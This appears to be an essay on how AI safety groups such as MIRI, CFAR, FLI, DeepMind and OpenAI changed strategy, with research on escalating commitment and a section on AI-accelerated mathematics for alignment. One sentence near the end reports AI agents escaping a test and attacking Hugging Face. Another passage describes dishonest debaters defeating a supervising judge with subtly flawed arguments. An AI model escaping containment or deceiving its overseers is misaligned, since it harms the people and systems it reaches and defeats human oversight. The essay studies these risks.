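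She changed her mind in 2020. She had come to think that getting large numbers of people to adopt the same view was useless in some predictable ways, and that she had done too much of it for CFAR and as a recruiter for MIRI. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) describes CFAR's next five years or so as "hibernation", although it ran four workshops in Czechia in 2022. When CFAR returned in September 2025, it asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", to show that it no longer aimed to be the main authority on the subject. All the instructors are now very part-time, partly so they can consider closing CFAR without fearing for their livelihoods. CFAR says it held its first mainline workshop since 2022 that November.

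A former employee who had worked at CFAR for three years warned readers against going. This person thought some of the staff had not reliably put participants' interests first, although this had not seemed to be a problem for at least 95% of participants. The warning described no specific incidents, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was. Salamon's own account agrees with the warning that the staff had aims for participants that the participants might not have shared.

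In CFAR's second change, Salamon was responding to evidence about what her methods did to people. CFAR gave up the purpose that had brought in most of its donations, and by late 2025 it had no proven plan for supporting itself. If progress in AI had determined its strategy, it would have recruited harder between 2020 and 2025.

### The Future of Life Institute turns against the race

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), some of whose founders had attended CFAR's workshops, tried at first to work with the companies building AI. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI researchers together with people who feared AI, and Elon Musk then gave it $10 million, mostly for research grants. At its Asilomar conference two years later, participants drew up 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind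 and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed the principles, but nobody had the power to enforce them.

FLI took a new approach on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, it asked all AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted developers to use the pause to write shared safety rules that independent experts would check, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. FLI said the pause was needed because companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build AIs that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Musk.

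No leading developer paused, and Musk himself was starting a new AI company, xAI. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and he published his TIME article a week after it appeared. The letter helped bring the idea of stopping AI development into ordinary political debate. But six months was very little time to write safety rules for systems whose workings nobody understood.

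FLI was unusually free to offend the technology industry because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency ether, had given it other cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. That money made a long public campaign possible, but FLI didn't demand a pause until almost two years later. The release of ChatGPT and the race that followed explain the timing much better than the donation does, because they showed that the voluntary approach of Asilomar was failing.

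In October 2025 FLI organized the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its supporters included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The 2023 letter had set a minimum period, which companies could have waited out, whereas the new statement set conditions but did not say who would decide when developers had met them. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai compares these conditions with his own objection to the Singularity Institute's old plan, since a small team building Friendly AI alone would have had neither scientific consensus nor public consent. FLI was still pressing for restraint at the time of the UN meetings of September 2026.

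### Peter Thiel and the founding of DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI and then use it to solve other problems. Legg took the dangers seriously, as his 2008 argument with Yudkowsky about friendliness shows. DeepMind's strategy was to build the AI and work on safety along the way, the approach Legg had recommended to the Singularity Institute.

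The institute helped DeepMind find investors. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit and hoped to meet Peter Thiel, then the institute's most important donor. Yudkowsky introduced them, and Thiel's investment firm became one of DeepMind's first large backers. Jaan Tallinn, another supporter of the institute, also invested. Yudkowsky had decided eight years earlier not to build an AI until he knew it was safe, and it is unclear why he then helped a company that intended to start building one. Wei Dai looked online for an explanation and did not find one.

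DeepMind's founders belonged to the same intellectual circle as FHI, and Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011. Their biggest change was selling DeepMind to Google in January 2014. They gained the computers and salaries their research needed, and Google reportedly agreed to an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. DeepMind later sought more independence from Google but didn't get it, and in 2023 Google merged it with the company's other main AI laboratory. The founders had hoped that careful people would control the first AGI, but after the sale their control depended on Google's consent.

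### OpenAI's moves toward secrecy and profit

Fear of that arrangement helped create OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public in the later legal dispute between Musk and OpenAI. Both men had also read about the dangers of AI. Altman thought *Superintelligence* was "the best thing I've seen" on the subject, according to Ough, and Musk praised the book and gave money to FHI.

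OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its researchers to publish their work, but its leaders did not expect this to last. On 2 January 2016 Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to Musk and others about an essay that criticized openness. The concern was that if a hard takeoff was possible and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything could help a careless developer with a lot of hardware. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought openness was the right strategy in the short term, because it helped with recruitment.

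OpenAI's public statements changed more slowly. In its April 2018 charter, it said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project with good values that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would decide whether a project met these conditions, so the promise is easy to avoid. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse, but released it that November. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the design secret for both safety and competitive reasons.

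OpenAI's founders gave up its purely nonprofit structure because by 2017 they thought that AGI would require far more computing power than donations could buy. Musk wanted control and left the board in early 2018 after the other founders refused. That December he told them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. In October 2025 it converted the company into a more ordinary one, and the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board.

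OpenAI did need more computing power, as later events confirmed. But needing more money justified forming a company only if OpenAI had to build AGI itself, and its founders had argued that it did because they feared leaving AGI to Google. The reasons for OpenAI's secrecy are less certain. Sutskever's email shows that the safety argument for secrecy came before OpenAI had any product to protect. By 2023, however, secrecy was also worth a lot of money to OpenAI, so its leaders would probably have chosen it even if the safety argument had been wrong.

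### Whether the Singularity Institute encouraged them

Steven Byrnes doubts Wei Dai's charge that the institute's plan drew DeepMind and OpenAI into the race. He would be surprised if Hassabis had started DeepMind partly because he expected the institute to succeed and wanted to beat it. Byrnes guesses that Hassabis saw the institute as a safety group that would never build anything powerful, and he notes that DeepMind took a very different technical approach. Altman's 2015 email supports Byrnes in the case of OpenAI, since the rival Altman names in it is Google.

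The institute's ideas and contacts may have helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the founding of OpenAI. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing a critic, and it suited him to suggest that Yudkowsky shared the responsibility. But Thiel did invest in DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's ownership of DeepMind.

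Wei Dai relays a report that Legg first learned about AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, but Legg also worked for Ben Goertzel around that time and would very probably have learned about it there. Few investors in 2010 would have considered a company that planned to build AGI, so the introduction to Thiel probably let DeepMind start sooner, although nobody can say by how long. Rising computing power and better neural networks would have drawn large companies into the field within a few years anyway.

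The institute probably sped up the race, but mainly through its publicity and contacts rather than by trying to build an AI. The people building AI also used an argument Yudkowsky had made before 2002, that careless projects would otherwise finish first. Altman may have reached it independently, since it occurs easily to anyone who wants to build something dangerous and believes their own intentions are good.

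### Agreement about the danger, disagreement about the response

| Organization | During the rise of neural networks, 2012 to 2017 | After ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Mathematical research, then a private search for a new kind of AI | Campaigned for a halt |
| FHI | Expanded AI safety research and added governance | Could barely act because of its conflict with the faculty |
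| CFAR | Made AI safety its official purpose | Remained mostly inactive |
| FLI | Paid for safety research and sought agreement with developers | Called for a pause |
| DeepMind | Built AI, with a safety team | Merged with Google's other main laboratory and built faster |
| OpenAI | Started as an open nonprofit to build AGI | Kept building, with less openness |

From 2012 to 2017, all six treated advanced AI as more urgent or put more resources into it. Open Philanthropy, which had no earlier commitment to it, also made it a priority in this period. This is what we would expect if progress in neural networks was strong evidence that powerful AI was coming. The evidence had much less influence on what kind of work they did. They mostly did more of what they were already good at: FHI wrote and hired academics, CFAR taught, FLI held conferences, and the companies wrote code.

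MIRI and FLI departed from this pattern in 2023, when they called for a stop within about a week of each other. FLI had spent years seeking agreement with the companies. Its leaders had not had a research program fail, and they did not share Yudkowsky's near certainty of disaster. The two groups' agreement despite these differences makes it more likely that they were responding to outside events, and less likely that MIRI changed only because of its own disappointments. However, they were not fully independent, since Tallinn had close ties to both.

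Most of these comparisons are weaker because the organizations shared people and money. CFAR came out of the Singularity Institute, and FLI's founders came partly from CFAR. Musk gave money to FLI, FHI and OpenAI, and had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. When these groups agree that AI is dangerous, their agreement should count as perhaps two or three separate opinions rather than six.

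Their disagreements are therefore more informative. Altman and Hassabis both signed the May 2023 statement on extinction, so they kept building despite seeing a danger. They differed from MIRI and FLI mainly over whether anyone could stop the race. In 2015 Altman thought nobody could, a convenient belief for someone who wanted to start an AI company. But the Singularity Institute believed much the same thing for most of its first two decades, when it had no product, no investors and hardly any money.

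## What helps an organization change its strategy for good reasons

Money does not explain why the Singularity Institute believed for so long that nobody could stop AI. Psychologists and sociologists have studied other reasons why people stick to a plan or abandon it. Most of their research concerns companies, political experts and established charities, so it applies only partly to small groups with strong beliefs.

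### Defending a past choice

The best-known experiment is in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), by the organizational psychologist Barry Staw. He had 240 business students play an executive at a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development, while the others learned that someone else had already chosen. All of them then saw results for the next five years, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

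Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing course of action when they are responsible for it, because they want to justify their first decision. Psychologists call this escalating commitment.

Later researchers often found the same pattern but disputed the reason for it. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks admitted to more bad loans after senior managers left. But *Preference-Based Escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) pointed out that people who choose an option usually like it, while people who inherit a choice often don't. Among people who liked the chosen option, responsibility for choosing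 it made little difference.

If Staw is right, an organization can get a fresh judgment of its strategy by putting someone new in charge, though the newcomer also needs different opinions if Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues are right. Appointing such a leader is harder for a group like MIRI, which attracts people who share its founder's views and has chosen its leaders from its own staff since 2011.

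The students also had clear profit figures, which research groups rarely get. Vague results should make escalation easier, because people can always hope that success is close. Yet in 2020 Soares ended a program he had helped design, so people can resist escalation.

### Explaining away a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In part of this work, he asked experts beforehand how likely an event was if their own theory was right, and how likely if a rival theory was right. Their answers determined how much a surprise should change their minds. Suppose an expert is 75% sure of a theory and gives an event an 80% chance if the theory is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence should fall to 50%.

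Experts whose forecasts failed usually changed their minds much less than this. Some said the event had almost happened or would still happen later. Others blamed a shock that nobody could have foreseen. Any of these excuses may be true, since a good theory can be wrong about a date, but people accept them too readily when they protect a favorite theory. Experts who explained the world with one big idea were worse at updating than those who combined many smaller ones.

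This research transfers fairly well to AI safety groups, which depend on forecasts and often have one big theory. Their failed forecasts are even easier to excuse, because many concern a distant event with no fixed date. Skeptics about AI can also excuse their failed forecasts. In a 2022 tournament that Tetlock helped to run, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records both gave AI less than a 10% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025, which gave those who had thought it very unlikely a reason to reconsider their theory too.

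### Funders, imitation and a shared culture

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) explained why organizations in the same field become alike. Funders and governments pressure them, their staff have similar training, and they copy successful organizations when they are unsure what works. The article offers a theory and does not measure how strong each influence is.

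The early AI safety groups responded to the same events with very different work, so copying one another seems to have had a limited effect on their strategies. Copying ought to be common in the field, since nobody can easily measure success. The influence of funders better explains the changes in strategy, at least for CFAR, whose donors cared mainly about AI for years before it made AI safety its official purpose.

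*Nonprofit Mission* (Minkoff and Powell, 2006) distinguishes charities that adapt their mission to new circumstances from those that let other pressures deflect them from it. The distinction is useful for small groups too, but outsiders often can't apply it without knowing people's motives. CFAR's change in 2016 could be an example of either.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2023) studied the AI safety community itself in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*. They examined its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, people on a forum might persuade a student that AI is dangerous, a donor might then fund the student's research, and forum members might use that research to persuade others. Both true and false beliefs can spread this way. The study applies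 directly to groups like MIRI, but it describes a culture and cannot show how much that culture changed any particular conclusion.

### Five practices

An organization can decide in advance what would count as failure. Simonson and Staw (1992) tested this with students in *Deescalation Strategies*. The students invested less in a losing product if they had set minimum targets beforehand, or if they expected to be judged on how carefully they decided rather than on the outcome. This is direct evidence, though only from a laboratory. In research, an organization with strict targets may end a good project because it is slow, and people may choose targets they are sure to meet. Leaders can also ignore a target, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

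Outside critics are most useful when they sincerely disagree. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. But critics seldom convert anyone. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had 11 people who worried about AI and 11 skeptics discuss the danger for weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' stayed near 0.1%, but both groups learned more about why they disagreed. Serious criticism also takes a lot of staff time, and an organization that keeps its research secret can hardly use it.

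Publishing reasons and dissent works best when people know before they decide that they will have to do it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgments. People were more self-critical when they expected to explain themselves to an audience whose opinions they didn't know. Those who had already committed to a choice mostly defended it, and those who knew what the audience wanted tended to agree with the audience. A strategy update written for loyal readers therefore may not improve the decision it explains, but it lets others check the reasoning later, as they can with Lisa Thiergart's forecast that regulation would be slow. But leaders may find it embarrassing to abandon a position they have defended in public.

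One reason to record rejected options, and the premises that ruled them out, is that memory is unreliable. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1975) reports that the students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to outcomes they believed had occurred. Planners at the RAND Corporation developed a related method for the US Army, which involves listing the assumptions a plan depends on and the signs that one of them is failing. The method is sensible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from planners' experience.

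Such a record would have helped the Singularity Institute, which rejected a ban on AI research because it thought the research needed only "a few computers". Anyone who reviewed that premise every year would probably have seen that it was wrong well before 2023. Keeping the record takes little work, but frequent reviews can restart old arguments and distract people from the plan they chose.

The best evidence that funders should not require a particular conclusion comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies paid for by the makers of drugs and medical devices reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Donors to AI safety rarely profit from a conclusion in the same way, but they can have a similar effect by choosing groups that already agree with them. A donor who leaves groups free to reach their own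 conclusions may end up paying for work that looks misguided. Open Philanthropy accepted that risk in 2016 when it gave MIRI money and published its doubts about MIRI's research.

### Whether AI mathematics reopens theoretical research

MIRI gave up its main research program in 2020 partly because the work was too slow for the deadline. AI has since made some kinds of theoretical work much faster. djbinder (2026) reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or people with heavy help from AIs, had solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

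Many such results are also cheap. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems its model had attempted, and 63% of these results were full solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimated very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000.

New organizations want to use this ability for safety. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to help. They want to do for AI what cryptographers did for secret messages. People used to invent codes, wait for someone to break them and then patch them, but cryptographers now define exactly what "secure" means and prove that a system meets the definition under stated assumptions.

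The comparison with cryptography is encouraging but limited, because cryptographers can define a secret message without deciding what people value. RESI says on its website that its approach "has to be" fast enough, which is a reason to hurry but not evidence that the approach will succeed. RESI also argues that definitions and proofs of impossibility could improve current systems before anyone has a complete solution. This is a better argument, because partial results could still be useful if time runs out.

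Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, is chief scientist of a second new group, Resolution. He has announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. One of Resolution's six research areas is agent foundations, the kind of work that made Open Philanthropy very doubtful about MIRI in 2016. Resolution is pursuing several approaches rather than relying on one, as MIRI considered doing in December 2020.

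Irving gave his reasons in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. AI should be able to speed up theory more than experiments, because it learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as with a proof. He also thinks the leading developers do almost no theory because experiments have always worked so well for them. A theorist can write down a simple model of a superintelligence even though developers can't yet experiment on one.

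Irving gave an example of a problem that theorists could study. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics questions in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win with long, complicated arguments that contained a flaw neither side could find. An AI that helps people supervise another AI could fail in the same way. Irving said the problem is easy to express mathematically but still has no good solution.

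A researcher at Resolution has already directed AI agents to turn a difficult known theorem into a form a computer can check, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*. The agents wrote about 600,000 lines in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. The theorem is useful for studying how neural networks learn, and Resolution is now building on the result. But the agents had a 112-page plan that closely followed existing literature, whereas in alignment people often don't yet know what the theorem should be.

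### Proofs and definitions

Several participants in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong discussion, thought this was the main obstacle. One said that many problems in agent foundations are either badly defined or too hard, and a working mathematician had the same impression. For instance, an AI choosing between two actions may need to work out what would happen if its own program gave a different answer. But a program's output is a mathematical fact, so the question resembles asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. Somebody has to decide what a sensible answer would look like before an AI can prove anything about it.

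TsviBT, a former MIRI researcher, doubted that anyone could even direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter, and thought that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to solving it. Others were more hopeful and recommended existing research programs, including Resolution's. One mathematician had used AI to produce more than 100 pages of open problems for colleagues. Such a list makes it easier for mathematicians to start, but how useful it is depends on the quality of its definitions.

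AI speeds up research more when proofs make up more of the work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reported that AI often did hours of mathematical work in minutes but raised dynomight's overall productivity by only about 50%, because it was still bad at other steps. Suppose a theory of alignment needs 30 years of work and AI makes the proofs almost instant. The theory would still take about 20 years if proofs were a third of the work, which is a 50% gain in speed, but only about three years if they were 90%.

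Irving hopes the right definitions are fairly simple and that good mathematicians could find some of them in six months or a year. He bases this on how few people have tried. That is a reason to try, but weak evidence that they would succeed, since a neglected problem can also be very hard. He told 80,000 Hours that he expected alignment to be harder to automate than other AI research. Developers notice when a new model is weak and can fix it, but if a superintelligence has the wrong goals, they may not get another chance.

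### A closer deadline

The same progress may also have left less time. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that its methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including how to "make AI better at making AI", and that one week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035 (Zvi, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Irving's most likely date for superintelligence was two to three years away, and Jurkovic's, early 2028, is sooner still. If Jurkovic's date is right, even the three years in the example would be too long.

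Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agreed that time was short but thought it was lucky that AI became superhuman at some kinds of research before it could act independently across much of the real world. People may therefore be able to use its research while they are still in control. This is a fair point, but the advantage may not last long, since AI agents had already escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face that summer.

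In a debate that August, which gustaf (2026) published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions. Irving strongly disagreed. The autumn's biggest mathematical results came after the debate, but they do not settle the disagreement because they concern problems that people had already stated precisely.

Writing out the premises of MIRI's 2020 decision separately makes it easier to see what has changed:

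| Premise in 2020 | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The research was moving too slowly | Much less true of proofs and programming, but still largely true of finding definitions |
| AGI might arrive before the research was finished | More likely |
| Rescuing the old research would take time from better plans | Less true, because AI can do much of the work cheaply |

Programming matters here because MIRI's abandoned research program involved a lot of it. Clark reports that the best AI could not fully rebuild any of the 200 programs in a difficult test in May 2026, but could fully rebuild 18.5% of them by October.

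MIRI's reason for stopping is therefore out of date, but its decision may still be right. The underlying theory may have been wrong, as Soares acknowledged, and faster work would not fix that. MIRI could investigate this with fairly little effort by giving its old code and notes to a current AI. However, using one of the best models would probably require sending an AI company the research that MIRI kept secret to avoid helping such companies.

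The case for new theoretical work is stronger, provided researchers focus on precise questions that could soon influence how developers train AI. Irving wants Resolution to publish obstacles as readily as successes. He pointed out some of the most famous results in computer science explain why a whole type of proof cannot work. A reasonable test, which Resolution and RESI could adopt now, is whether their results cause any leading developer to change its training methods by the end of 2027.

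None of this is a good reason to give up on slowing AI down. Irving answered "now" when asked when a slowdown should happen. It would give theorists more time to find the right definitions, the part of their work that AI has helped with least.
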